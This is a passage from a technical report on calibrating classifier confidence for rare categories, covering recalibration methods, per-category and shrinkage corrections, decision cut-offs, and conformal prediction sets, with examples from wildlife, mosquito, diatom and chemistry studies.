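People usually rebalance training data to find more of the rare items. A classifier that is calibrated for a 1% event may never give it a probability above 0.5, and in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations the median recall for such events was 0%. Rebalancing raises recall, but so does lowering the threshold. A probability of 0.5 in the rebalanced data corresponds to a probability of π, the event's share of the data, in the original mix, so answering "yes" above π should find about the same items. For the ovarian tumours, the ordinary model found about 30% of the cancers at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.19, the share of cancers in the training data, it performed about as well as the rebalanced models did at 0.5, with all of them finding between 69% and 75% of the cancers and correctly clearing between 74% and 78% of the benign tumours. Lowering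 the threshold also leaves the ordinary model's probabilities calibrated.

Changing the threshold or adding a constant to all log-odds can't improve how a classifier ranks items, so if rebalancing improves the ranking, the classifier must have learned something different from the changed data. Liu found small gains of this kind for tree ensembles with SMOTE, which raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, while undersampling lowered it to 0.839. Across ten tasks, Andersen and colleagues noted only one improvement, from 0.88 to 0.91, in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Intharah and colleagues report that new variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but that independent studies find smaller gains with strong models and well-chosen thresholds. They still acknowledge that oversampling helps in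 some settings, and their evidence covers only tabular data.

When there are many categories and missing a rare one is as bad as missing a frequent one, the best answer is the category that would be most probable if all were equally common. A balanced test rewards the same choice. On ImageNet-LT, adjusting the last layer on balanced data raised the accuracy of Zhong and colleagues' network from 45.7% to between 50% and 51%. To get both better answers and usable probabilities, one can choose the answer using the balanced scores and take its confidence from the probabilities for the real mix of categories. That confidence will sometimes be low, because the chosen answer may not be the most probable one in that mix.

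Undersampling is also practical when only a few hundred items out of millions are rare, because discarding most of the common ones greatly reduces the computation needed for training and loses relatively little information about the rare category. The classifier's output then needs a correction before anyone reads it as a probability, and the labelled data for checking that correction should have the same mix of rare and common items as in use.

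## Recalibrating confidence for rare categories

The prior-odds formula needs no labelled data because it corrects only a known change in how common each category is. No such formula exists for the effects of noisy scores, lookalikes and memorised examples. Correcting for them means comparing the classifier's confidence with the right answers on labelled items held out from training, fitting a small second model to the difference, and using that model to adjust all later confidences. Rare categories have few of these labelled items, so the main choice is how much data to use from other categories. A single correction for all categories has plenty of data but may not suit the rare ones, while a separate correction for each category may rest on only five predictions.

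### The basic methods

*Temperature scaling* divides all of the classifier's scores by one number T before the softmax or sigmoid. With T = 2, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the predicted category stays the same. Practitioners usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss (the usual training loss) on the held-out items.

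*Platt scaling* adds an offset b, which moves every log-odds value by the same amount. For a yes-or-no question with log-odds z, the corrected probability is the sigmoid of z/T + b.

*Histogram binning* sorts held-out predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its bin. If 30 of the 50 predictions between 0.85 and 0.95 were correct, every later confidence in that range becomes 0.6. This can correct an error of any shape, but it needs enough data in every bin and erases differences in confidence within each bin.

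*Isotonic regression* corrects confidences with the non-decreasing curve from the section on diagrams without bins. It works badly with few examples. The curve fitted to the seven predictions in that section would change a confidence of 0.55 to 0 and one of 0.95 to 1.

*Scaling-binning* fits a curve first, then replaces the confidences in each bin with the curve's average over that bin.

With K categories, one can also treat each category as a yes-or-no question, correct its probability separately, and rescale the results to sum to 1. *Vector scaling* keeps the softmax and fits a slope and an offset for each category, or 2K numbers in total. *Matrix scaling* lets each category's corrected score depend on the scores of all K categories, which requires fitting K(K + 1) numbers, or about a million for ImageNet's thousand categories.

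### What a shared correction cannot fix

If a rare category had a base rate of 10% but made up half of a classifier's training data, the classifier's log-odds for that category would always be 2.2 too high.

| Stated probability | Stated log-odds | Correct log-odds | Correct probability | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.2 | −4.4 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2.2 | 0.1 | none works |
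| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.5 | infinite |

No single temperature can correct all three rows, because dividing the log-odds by T moves them towards or away from zero and leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Schwinger and colleagues give this as their reason for trying Platt scaling on bird recordings. Adding an offset of −2.2 to the log-odds corrects every row.

If the frequent categories need no offset and make up 98% of the held-out predictions, the best shared offset is close to zero and barely corrects the rare categories. More flexible curves have the same limitation. In the first example of this report, any correction that depends only on the confidence gives all 10,000 answers at 0.95 the same new value. The best shared value is still 0.95, so the rare category stays overconfident by 25 points.

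### One correction per frequency band

Kranzlein and colleagues compared shared and separate corrections for their two taggers. They fitted each method on development data, once for all tags together and once for each of their five frequency groups, and measured the errors on test data:

| Correction | CCG, all tags | CCG, noun tag | CCG, rarest group | LSR, all tags | LSR, most frequent group | LSR, rarest group |
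|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .0167 | .0183 | .0396 | .0330 | .0356 | .0553 |
| Scaling-binning, shared | .0065 | .0225 | .0390 | .0144 | .0105 | .0534 |
| Scaling-binning, by group | .0019 | .0049 | .0114 | .0159 | .0269 | .0153 |
| Isotonic regression, shared | .0024 | .0226 | .0276 | .0130 | .0161 | .0374 |
| Isotonic regression, by group | .0032 | .0230 | .0228 | .0124 | .0132 | .0142 |
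| Histogram binning, shared | .0047 | .0286 | .0422 | .0086 | .0298 | .0409 |
| Histogram binning, by group | .0028 | .0254 | .0218 | .0110 | .0222 | .0145 |

On the rarest CCG tags, scaling-binning cut the error by 71% when fitted by group, but by only 1.5% when fitted on all tags together. Histogram binning fitted on all tags together slightly increased the error on these tags. In the rarest LSR group, all three methods cut the error by more than 70% when fitted by group. Chance alone could explain the errors that remain in that group and the .0114 for CCG.

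The error over all tags is a poor guide to which version to use. For LSR, shared histogram binning has a lower overall error than the version fitted by group (.0086 against .0110) but almost three times that version's error for the rarest tags.

The noun tag, the most common one, was already fairly well calibrated, and every correction it shared with other tags made its calibration worse. Isotonic regression and histogram binning did so even when fitted to the noun tag separately, with plenty of data. Kranzlein and colleagues attribute this to unlucky, wide bins, which may explain the result for histogram binning but not for isotonic regression. When a frequent category is already well calibrated, leaving it uncorrected is reasonable.

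One weakness of the comparison is that Kranzlein and colleagues measured the error in the same groups they used for the correction, so opposite errors among the 382 rarest tags could still cancel out. The corrected probabilities for a word also no longer sum to 1, because the method leaves out every probability below 0.01.

### One correction per category

Panchenko and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each predicted category, which targets top-label calibration directly. Their main test used a random forest on the five-category synthetic data mentioned earlier. They also tested networks on real data, including a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table shows how the ECE changed compared with fitting the same method on all categories together. Beta calibration is a variant of Platt scaling with one more parameter.

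| Method | Synthetic, imbalanced | Synthetic, balanced | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −3% | +1% | −13% |
| Beta calibration | −52% | −60% | +15% |
| Isotonic regression | −25% | −7% | +38% |
| Histogram binning | −19% | −1% | −16% |

Fitting each category separately helped isotonic regression and histogram binning more when the data was imbalanced. On CIFAR-10, which has at most 1,000 test images per category, separate isotonic curves were clearly harmful. The smallest category in the imbalanced data still made up about a tenth of the items, so none was truly rare. With ten predictions per category instead of hundreds, flexible curves would very probably do worse.

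Schwinger and colleagues tried a separate correction for each species with much less data. For each set of recordings, they used the first ten minutes to fit either a temperature or a slope and an offset for each species, and tested these corrections on the rest. They also fitted one correction for all species on the POW recordings and applied it everywhere. The figures below are for AudioProtoPNet and give the average confidence minus the observed share, in percentage points. Common species count more in this average.

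| Recordings | Uncorrected | Shared temperature | Shared Platt scaling | Temperature per species | Platt scaling per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 11.7 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| SNE | 8.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −2.8 | −0.6 |
| PER | 6.2 | −6.6 | −7.1 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| UHH | −1.2 | −12.4 | −12.4 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| POW | −6.9 | −19.8 | −17.6 | −9.6 | −0.4 |

Fitting Platt scaling separately for each species brought the average gap below one point in all five sets. Fitting a separate temperature for each species worsened calibration in UHH and POW, and in a sixth set, HSN, it changed the gap from 1.1 to −4.4 points. Corrections shared across species did far more damage, making the gap in UHH about ten times as large.

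The shared corrections even worsened calibration on the POW recordings, on which Schwinger and colleagues had fitted them. This is probably because the fit counts every score equally, while the reported average gives common species more weight. Most scores belong to species that aren't calling, and AudioProtoPNet's low scores tend to be too high. A correction that lowers them also lowers the scores of common species, which were already too low in POW.

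The near-zero gaps for Platt scaling are weaker evidence of good calibration than they seem. On the data used for fitting, the best offset always makes a species' average confidence equal to its observed share. So we should expect a small average gap on similar recordings, even if half the predictions scored 0.9 are still wrong. Schwinger and colleagues suggest giving rare species their own corrections, but they don't report the corrected results separately for rare and common species.

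Ten minutes is also very little data for a rare species, since it makes only 120 five-second clips. At the average rate of annotations in the SSW recordings, these clips would contain about 30 annotations for 81 species, so most species would have none. The best offset for a species that never calls in the fitting data is minus infinity, which would set all its later probabilities to zero. The fitting procedure probably prevented this, because it takes 1,000 steps of roughly 0.001 each and can therefore change the offset by only about 1 if it starts from no correction.

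The same limit may have held back some useful corrections. For ConvNeXt on UHH, temperature scaling per species reduced the gap from −16.1 to −4.1 points, but Platt scaling only reduced it to −15.5. Since Platt scaling with an offset of zero is the same as temperature scaling, a completed Platt fit should rarely do so much worse.

### Shrinkage toward the band

A better way to limit a correction is shrinkage, which keeps a category's correction close to the correction for its frequency band when the category has little data, and lets it differ more when the category has more data.

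Suppose a category has eight held-out answers at confidences around 0.9, and five were right. In its band as a whole, 70% of such answers were right. A correction based only on the category would give 62.5%, and one based only on the band would give 70%. Shrinkage with a prior weight of 20 adds 20 imaginary answers to the category's own data, of which 70%, or 14, are right:

(5 + 14) / (8 + 20) = 19/28 = 68%

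The estimate moves towards the category's own share as its data grows:

| Right answers | Own share | Weight of own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | – | 0% | 70% |
| 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 29% | 68% |
| 50 of 80 | 62.5% | 80% | 64% |
| 500 of 800 | 62.5% | 98% | 63% |

The prior weight should depend on how much true accuracy varies among the categories in a band. If the true accuracies have mean p and standard deviation s, the matching weight is p(1 − p)/s² − 1. When p is 70%, a weight of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a weight of 100 to less than 5.

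One can estimate s from the data by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance between categories. If many categories with eight answers each have observed shares with a standard deviation of 19 points, chance alone would produce about 16 points. The real variation between categories then has a standard deviation of √(19² − 16²) ≈ 10 points, which gives a weight of about 20.

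Shrinkage works poorly if one unusual category dominates the band. In an earlier example, lynx predictions at 0.9 were right 63% of the time, those for twelve other rare categories were right 95% of the time, and the average was 76%. If one of the twelve had only two predictions, both right, a prior weight of 20 would give it an estimate of 78%, which is far too low. Treating lynx separately would solve this.

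The same idea works for offsets. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, fit an offset for each category on held-out data and then pull it towards the mean of its frequency group:

new offset = (1 − λ) × own offset + λ × group mean, with λ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the category's own offset and ν² is the variance due to real differences. In the example with eight answers, σ is about 0.77 and ν about 0.48 on the log-odds scale, so λ is 0.72, close to the weight of 20/28 given to the band above.

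Wang and colleagues report results by frequency, counting the rarest 80% of categories as rare. On ImageNet-LT, the offsets raised the share of rare items whose correct category ranked first from 47.4% to 59.9%, but lowered it for frequent items from 76.7% to 67.8%. For a collection of rare genetic diseases, the share rose from 62.9% to 78.5% for the rarer diseases and from 64.7% to 66.5% for the others. These figures cover only items whose correct category was among the classifier's top ten. All the measures concern ranking rather than calibration, so they show that a stabilised offset per category is workable, but not that the resulting probabilities are correct.

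Wang and colleagues also show that no fixed offset can correct every error. In their example, a classifier gives a photograph of a leopard a probability of 30% for "leopard" and 70% for "cat", and gives a photograph of a cat 33% for "leopard" and 67% for "cat". An offset large enough to correct the first answer would make the second one wrong. An offset can make the average probability for "leopard" right, but some individual probabilities will still be too high and others too low.

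A practical design for calibration combines several levels of sharing:

corrected log-odds = z/T + b + b(band) + b(category)

All categories share T and b, and each band has its own offset. The last term is the category's deviation from its band, and a penalty keeps it near zero unless the data clearly supports a larger value. A new category with no held-out answers therefore gets its band's correction.

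### Which methods do best in general

CalArena, published by Berta and colleagues in May 2026, is the largest comparison of recalibration methods. It covers nearly 2,000 pairs of data sets and classifiers, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression on tabular data to recent vision transformers. On problems with two categories, the three best methods on average were Platt scaling and two close relatives, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. All three apply a sigmoid to a simple function of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities.

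Platt scaling did worse when applied to probabilities, which is how the software library scikit-learn applies it. On the two-category image tasks, it lowered the Brier score by 0.011 instead of 0.034. The difference may matter even more for rare categories, because 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009 as probabilities but by 2.3 in log-odds.

With more than two categories, structured matrix scaling, a form of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the amount of data and the number of categories, performed best. On image tasks with up to about 200 categories, it lowered the Brier score by 0.052 on average, compared with 0.041 for a single temperature. Matrix scaling without penalties has the same number of parameters but raised the score by 0.101. The gains for tabular data were much smaller, and close to zero for the most advanced tabular models on tasks with more than two categories.

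The results for ImageNet, averaged over eight networks, are the most relevant to rare categories:

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in ECE (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single temperature | −0.003 | −3.2 | 0 |
| Vector scaling with penalties | −0.003 | −3.2 | 0 |
| Vector scaling without penalties | 0.000 | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| Platt scaling per category | −0.001 | −2.9 | −0.2 |
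| Isotonic regression per category | +0.015 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Histogram binning per category, equal-count bins | +0.651 | −2.8 | −73.7 |

Histogram binning with equal-count bins improved the ECE almost as much as a single temperature, but it ruined the classifier's predictions, probably because each of the thousand categories has a base rate of only 0.1%. With ten equal-count bins, the top bin holds 10% of all images, so even if it contains every image of a category, the corrected probability can't exceed 1% before rescaling. A clear lynx and a vaguely cat-like shadow in that bin would get the same value. Equal-count bins cause the same problem for any rare category when applied to all its scores.

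In CalArena, Berta and colleagues report no results by category frequency, and ImageNet's categories are all about equally common. Their main measure is an average over all items, so rare categories count for little. A method could score best and still leave predictions for a band of rare categories badly overconfident. The benchmark results do support using smooth curves instead of bins, and adding penalties when each category has its own parameters.

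### Corrections for long-tailed data

Some methods use the category frequencies directly, which avoids fitting separate parameters. Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, start from a single temperature T and give category k the temperature

Tₖ = T + 0.1 × (size of category k / size of the largest category)

On CIFAR-100-LT with a 100:1 imbalance, the fitted temperature was 2.01, which the adjustment raises to 2.11 for the largest category and 2.02 for the smallest. The adjustment is small and had a small effect. The single temperature cut the ECE from 32.8% to 3.7%, and the adjusted temperatures cut it to 2.8%. On ImageNet-LT, the ECE fell from 8.5% to 3.5% with the single temperature and to 2.1% with the adjusted ones.

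Islam and colleagues assume that models are more overconfident for frequent categories than for rare ones. This is often true on a balanced test set but may not be true in deployment. They report errors only for whole test sets, so it's unclear which categories improved.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) set the temperature for each prediction according to its confidence. If q is the share of held-out predictions with the same or lower confidence, the temperature is a(1 − q) + b, where a and b are positive numbers fitted to held-out data. The least confident predictions therefore get the highest temperature. On CIFAR-100-LT at 100:1, this method lowered the ECE of five networks from 46–53% to 2–8%, while a single temperature only lowered it to 40–49%. On ImageNet-LT, a single temperature made four of the five networks slightly worse.

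These results are hard to reconcile with those of Islam and colleagues, who succeeded with a single temperature. The two groups may have fitted the temperature on different mixes of categories. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their held-out data as highly skewed, and a temperature that suits a long-tailed mix can be far too low for a balanced test set. However, they fitted their own method to the same kind of data, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

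They also tried replacing the straight line in q with a curve of several segments. At 100:1, the ECE of the larger transformer rose from 8.4% with the line to 8.8% with ten segments. The increase is small but consistent with overfitting.

Like any correction based on confidence alone, this one gives the same new confidence to two answers with the same original confidence and the same scores for the remaining categories, even if one names a rare category and the other a frequent one. The large drop in overall ECE therefore doesn't show that confidence in rare categories became reliable, and the main results include no figures by frequency band.

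### Checking a correction

The data for checking a correction must be separate from the data used to fit it. Histogram binning, for example, has no calibration error on its fitting data, because it sets each bin's confidence to the share observed in that bin. Using the test results to choose the number of bins, the prior weight or the method causes a milder version of the same problem.

If labels are scarce, one can split the held-out items into five parts, fit the correction on four, check it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for checking. Related items, such as clips from the same hour or photographs from the same camera, should stay in the same part. One can then fit the final correction on all the items.

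The next step is to redraw the split diagram with the same frequency bands and intervals. A second diagram with different groups, such as one that splits the rare band in half or shows its largest category separately, can reveal errors that cancelled out within the groups used for fitting.

A correction should also improve a proper score, such as the Brier score or log loss. A proper score has the best expected value when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Berta and colleagues explain that a correction that uses only the classifier's output can't make the classifier better at telling categories apart, so any real improvement in the score must come from better calibration. If the correction erases useful differences between predictions, the score gets worse.

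The score needs splitting by band as well. In the example with 10,000 answers at 0.95, suppose fresh data has the same shares right and a correction changes the confidence to 0.70 for the rare category and to 0.955 for the frequent one. Counting only whether each answer was right, the Brier scores are:

| Answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent category (9,800) | 0.0430 | 0.0430 |
| Rare category (200) | 0.2725 | 0.2100 |
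| All (10,000) | 0.0476 | 0.0463 |

The improvement for the rare category is 0.0625, with a 95% margin of about 0.03. With only 20 rare answers, the margin would be 0.10, too wide to confirm that the correction helped. Each prediction should stay in the band of the classifier's original answer. Otherwise, a correction that changes some answers would also change which items the comparison includes.

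The Brier score and log loss differ most at low probabilities. If a rare label's true probability is 1% but the classifier gives it 0.01%, the expected Brier score is only about 1% higher than with the correct probability, while the expected log loss is about 65% higher. Log loss is therefore better for detecting classifiers that give rare labels far too little probability. But it becomes infinite if a correction assigns a probability of 0 to a label that then occurs, which can happen with isotonic regression. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score for that reason. For rare labels, it makes sense to report both scores and to treat an infinite log loss as a fault in the correction.

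## Deciding how far to trust a stated confidence

How accurate a classifier's stated confidence needs to be depends on how much harm could come from wrongly acting on its answer or wrongly ignoring it. For a rare category, how far to trust the confidence also depends on how many of the classifier's answers in that category people have checked.

### When an answer is worth acting on

Suppose a ranger can drive out whenever a camera reports a lynx, and a pointless trip costs four times as much as missing a lynx. If the answer is right with probability p, driving out costs 4 × (1 − p) on average and staying at home costs p. Driving out is cheaper when p is above 0.8. For any two costs,

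threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose one pointless trip is as bad as four missed lynxes. A ranger should then act on a "lynx" answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.95 passes that threshold, but if only 70% of such answers are right, the ranger should not go. Acting on 100 of them would cause 30 pointless trips, which are as bad as 120 missed lynxes, while ignoring all 100 would miss only 70.

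If a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.2, and the ranger should go whether the accuracy is 95% or 70%, so the same 25-point error in confidence would do no harm. The labelled data only has to show whether the accuracy is above the threshold, which often takes fewer labels than measuring it precisely.

Asking an expert is often a third option. Suppose the expert is always right and checking a picture costs half as much as missing a lynx. With the original costs, asking is cheaper than driving out if p is below 0.875, and cheaper than ignoring the picture if p is above 0.5. Driving out is therefore the cheapest choice if the true probability is 95%, and asking the expert is cheapest if it is 70%. If the expert costs more than 0.8 times as much as missing a lynx, asking is never the cheapest choice.

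### How many answers to check

If 5% or more of a category's answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 59 randomly chosen answers would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Someone who checks 59 and finds no errors can therefore be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 answers without an error. Each error found raises the number needed:

| Errors found | To show under 20% wrong | To show under 5% wrong | To show under 1% wrong |
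|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 22 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 30 | 124 | 628 |

The ranger, whose threshold is 0.8, only needs the column for 20%, so 14 correct answers in a row would be enough.

Requiring no errors in 59 answers is a strict test. Perfectly calibrated answers at 0.95 confidence contain about three errors in 59 on average, and pass only about one time in twenty. Even a category with a true error rate of 1% passes only 55% of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the category is bad, and a confidence interval around the observed share of correct answers is more informative.

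Readers should also decide how many answers to check before they start. Extending the check from 59 answers to 93 after finding one error, and passing the category if there are no more, raises the chance of passing a category with a 5% error rate from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

For a rare category, an expert can check far fewer images by sampling only from the classifier's confident answers. Suppose the classifier answers "lynx" with a confidence of 0.9 or more for one image in 1,000. A random sample of all images would need about 59,000 images to include 59 of these answers. If the classifier runs on every image first, the expert can draw 59 images at random from these answers and label only those. Like grouping by answer, this selection uses only the classifier's output, so it doesn't bias the measured accuracy. The sample should still cover many cameras and dates.

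Sampling by true category doesn't work, for the same reason that a diagram grouped that way misleads. A collection of confirmed lynxes contains none of the house cats that the classifier mistook for lynxes, so the answer "lynx" would look perfectly reliable even if most such answers were wrong in practice.

A test set that covers all categories includes some cats, but usually far too few. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) tests a model of British wildlife on a tenth of each species' labelled images, from a collection that had been curated towards a balance between species. The mean confidence was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every species. The labels include 1,629 pine martens and 2,089 grey squirrels, so the test set has about 163 and 209 of them.

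Suppose the model finds all 163 pine martens and mistakes one of the 209 squirrels for a pine marten. Then 99.4% of its "pine marten" answers are right. If squirrels outnumber pine martens by 100 to 1 in the woods, the same error rate produces 48 false answers for every 100 right ones, so only 68% are right. Even if the model had made no mistakes on the 209 squirrels, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, and at that rate only 41% of its "pine marten" answers there would be right.

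Checking for missed cases requires a second sample, drawn from the items to which the classifier gave some other answer. For the diagnosis-coding system in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, a code group's frequency had much more effect on the share of cases found than on the share of answers that were right.

### A cut-off for each category

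A single cut-off for all categories assumes that a confidence of 0.9 means the same for each of them. Checked answers make it possible to set cut-offs separately. Saeed, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2026), in *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, describe a way to do this for BirdNET, a program that recognises birds by their sounds. An expert first listens to a random sample of detections spread over species and confidence levels. For each species, one then fits the probability that a detection with confidence c is correct:

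P(correct | c) = sigmoid(β₀ + β₁ × log(c/(1 − c)))

This is Platt scaling applied to the confidence in an answer. Solving it for a target accuracy π gives the cut-off c*:

log(c*/(1 − c*)) = (log(π/(1 − π)) − β₀) / β₁

If "lynx" answers at 0.95 are right 70% of the time and the slope β₁ is 1, then β₀ is −2.1. The cut-off is then 0.970 for the ranger's 80% target and 0.987 for the 90% target used by Saeed and colleagues. Answers exactly at the 0.987 cut-off are right 90% of the time, so the accepted answers as a whole are right somewhat more often. When the cut-off is set by weighing gains against losses, accuracy at the cut-off is what matters, because accepting an answer there should neither gain nor lose anything.

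Saeed and colleagues' method fits one curve to all species together and a separate curve for each species with at least eight checked clips, which must include both right and wrong detections. Experts had not yet checked any clips, so the method is still untested on these recordings, and the published results use a confidence of 0.50 for every species.

Eight clips give only a rough estimate of the cut-off. If all eight have a confidence of 0.95, six are right, and the slope is known to be 1, the estimated cut-off for 90% accuracy is 0.983, with a 95% interval from about 0.92 to 0.996. Estimating the slope as well adds uncertainty. If the four least confident clips are all wrong and the four most confident are all right, the best-fitting slope is infinite, and the cut-off could lie anywhere in the gap between the two groups.

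For a category with too few checked answers, one can start from the curve for its frequency band and move towards the category's own curve as labels come in, as with shrinkage in recalibration. Until then, answers from a category that is worse than its band will be accepted too readily. Where mistakes are serious, it is safer to send every answer for that category to an expert. This takes little work for a single rare category, because it produces few answers, and each review adds to the evidence. With one "lynx" answer a week, the ranger would have 14 checks in about three months. Reviewing hundreds of rare categories this way takes much more work.

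Knowledge from outside the classifier can also help. BirdNET reported the Tawny Owl, a bird of European and Asian woodland, 466 times in summer recordings from a zoo in Abu Dhabi, with confidences of up to 0.999. No practical confidence cut-off would have removed these detections. Saeed and colleagues removed them by filtering out species that don't occur at that place and season, which is equivalent to using a base rate close to zero. They note that some of the sounds may have come from captive owls. If so, BirdNET identified those sounds correctly, but it would still be wrong to count them as wild birds.

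### What cut-offs did to mosquitoes and diatoms

Two studies from October 2026 show what happens to rare categories when a single cut-off applies to all of them. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites*, trained a classifier to tell nine species apart by the sound of their wings, and tested it on 4,202 clips recorded under conditions that the classifier had not met for those species. They then kept only the most confident answers:

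| Share of clips kept | Accuracy | Accuracy averaged over species |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| 40% | – | 33.3% (highest) |
| 5% | 60.0% | 26.7% |

Ordinary accuracy nearly tripled, to 60%, but the average over species hardly rose and then fell below its starting value. When Gong and colleagues kept a tenth of all clips, they kept 53% of the clips of one species but only 3% of those of *Anopheles gambiae*, a major carrier of malaria. Someone who saw only the rise in ordinary accuracy would think the filter worked well, even though it had discarded nearly all the *Anopheles gambiae* clips.

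The classifier mistook all 40 test clips of *Anopheles dirus*, the species with the fewest recordings, for other species. Its mean confidence on these clips was 0.73, among the highest for any species. The mean is calculated by true species, not by the classifier's answer, so it doesn't show how reliable the answer "*Anopheles dirus*" is. In a reliability diagram, the 40 errors would lower the points for the species the classifier named instead. Users can't filter out these errors by confidence without also losing many correct answers.

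Gong and colleagues explain the failure by saying that confidence follows how common and how easy a species is. *Anopheles dirus* is an exception, since it was the rarest species and got high confidence. The change in recording conditions probably did more damage than rarity. Mean confidence was 0.74 for right answers and 0.62 for wrong ones, which makes about 0.65 overall, against an accuracy of 23%. An overconfidence of 42 points across the whole test set can't come from the rare species alone. (These figures come from a single training run.)

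Giving a coarser answer helped more than filtering. When Gong and colleagues scored only the genus, average accuracy rose from 30% for nine species to 50% for three genera, although guessing among three genera would give 33%. Mosquito control programmes often need to know the genus, but the classifier still assigned 47% of the *Anopheles* clips to another genus.

*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for diatoms, microscopic algae whose species indicate the quality of river water. The classifier distinguishes 759 kinds and was right on 95% of 7,090 test images. After temperature scaling, N'gadi and colleagues accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.934 and sent the remaining 33.8% of the images to experts. Macro-F1, a score that combines missed items and false alarms and counts every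 kind equally, was 90.4% for all images and 99.0% for the accepted ones.

The images sent to experts included every test image of three rare species, each with less than 0.3% of the training data. N'gadi and colleagues see this as the system recognising the limits of its knowledge. Sending these images to experts does prevent confident mistakes on them. But the 99.0% doesn't measure how well the classifier identifies those species, because the classifier accepted none of their images.

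The experts would have to review a third of the test set, or about 2,400 images, although the classifier made only about 355 errors in total. Even if the cut-off caught every error, at least 85% of the images they reviewed would already be classified correctly. Images just below the cut-off are the least worthwhile to review, because only one in 15 of them is wrong if the confidences are accurate. A cut-off of 0.934 therefore makes sense if leaving an error uncorrected is about 15 times as bad as having to review an image.

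A lower cut-off for common species and full review of rare ones would probably use the experts' time better. N'gadi and colleagues also call for species-specific rules. But their calibration data has only 2,835 images, fewer than four per species on average, so most species would need to share a cut-off with others. The share of images sent to experts may also differ for real water samples, because the collection comes from atlases and its 50 most common species make up only 27% of the images.

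A second opinion can also come from a language model. The diagnosis-coding system sent 32% of its cases to one and reordered its own candidate codes, which together raised accuracy from 74.3% to 83.2%. Asking a large language model about every case gave 81.0%. The system chose which cases to send by predicting where the language model would help, not by confidence alone. It remained weakest on rare code groups, so a second model doesn't replace checking them.

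### Sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

A classifier can also return several categories instead of one doubtful answer. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true category at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The common version works like this:

1. Take n labelled items held out from training, and note the probability that the classifier gave to the true category of each.
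2. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, the limit is the one at position 0.1 × (n + 1), rounded down. With 99 items this is the tenth lowest.
3. For a new item, return every category whose probability is at least as high as the limit.

If the limit is 0.15 and a new photograph gets 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for lynx and 0.05 for fox, the set contains cat and lynx. If the new item comes from the same source as the 99 others, the probability the classifier gives its true category is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it falls below the limit at most 10% of the time. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated for this to hold.

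The 90% is an average over all items, so it mostly reflects the frequent categories. The calibrated lynx classifier from earlier is right on 98.8% of its images. Sets that contain only its answer would meet a 90% target, but they would include "lynx" for only 44% of the lynxes.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured this on four collections of chemical compounds with two categories each. They aimed for 90% and compared a single limit with a separate limit for each category:

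| Task | Share of the rarer category | Rarer category covered, single limit | Rarer category covered, separate limits | Mean set size, single → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Entering the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

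The overall guarantee fixes average coverage, so for each point the frequent category is above the average, the rarer one must be below it by one point times the ratio of their sizes. In the second task, the frequent category was covered 98.1% of the time, 7.9 points above the overall 90.2%. It was 3.26 times as common as the rarer category, whose coverage should therefore have been 26 points below the overall figure. The measured shortfall was 25 points. In the last task, prediction sets that never included "toxic" would still contain the correct label 92% of the time, so a method could meet a 90% target without identifying any toxic compounds.

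Separate limits correct the coverage but produce larger sets. With two categories, a mean size of 1.75 means that at least three quarters of the sets contain both, and such a set doesn't show which category the compound belongs to. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov argue that sending these compounds to a laboratory is still worth the money. They value a right call at 1, a wrong one at −5 and a laboratory test at −0.5, and find that testing these compounds turns a loss into a gain. At these values, a call is better than a test if it is right more than 75% of the time. But their calculation covers only decisions about the rarer category, so it leaves out the cost of testing compounds from the frequent category that also get both labels.

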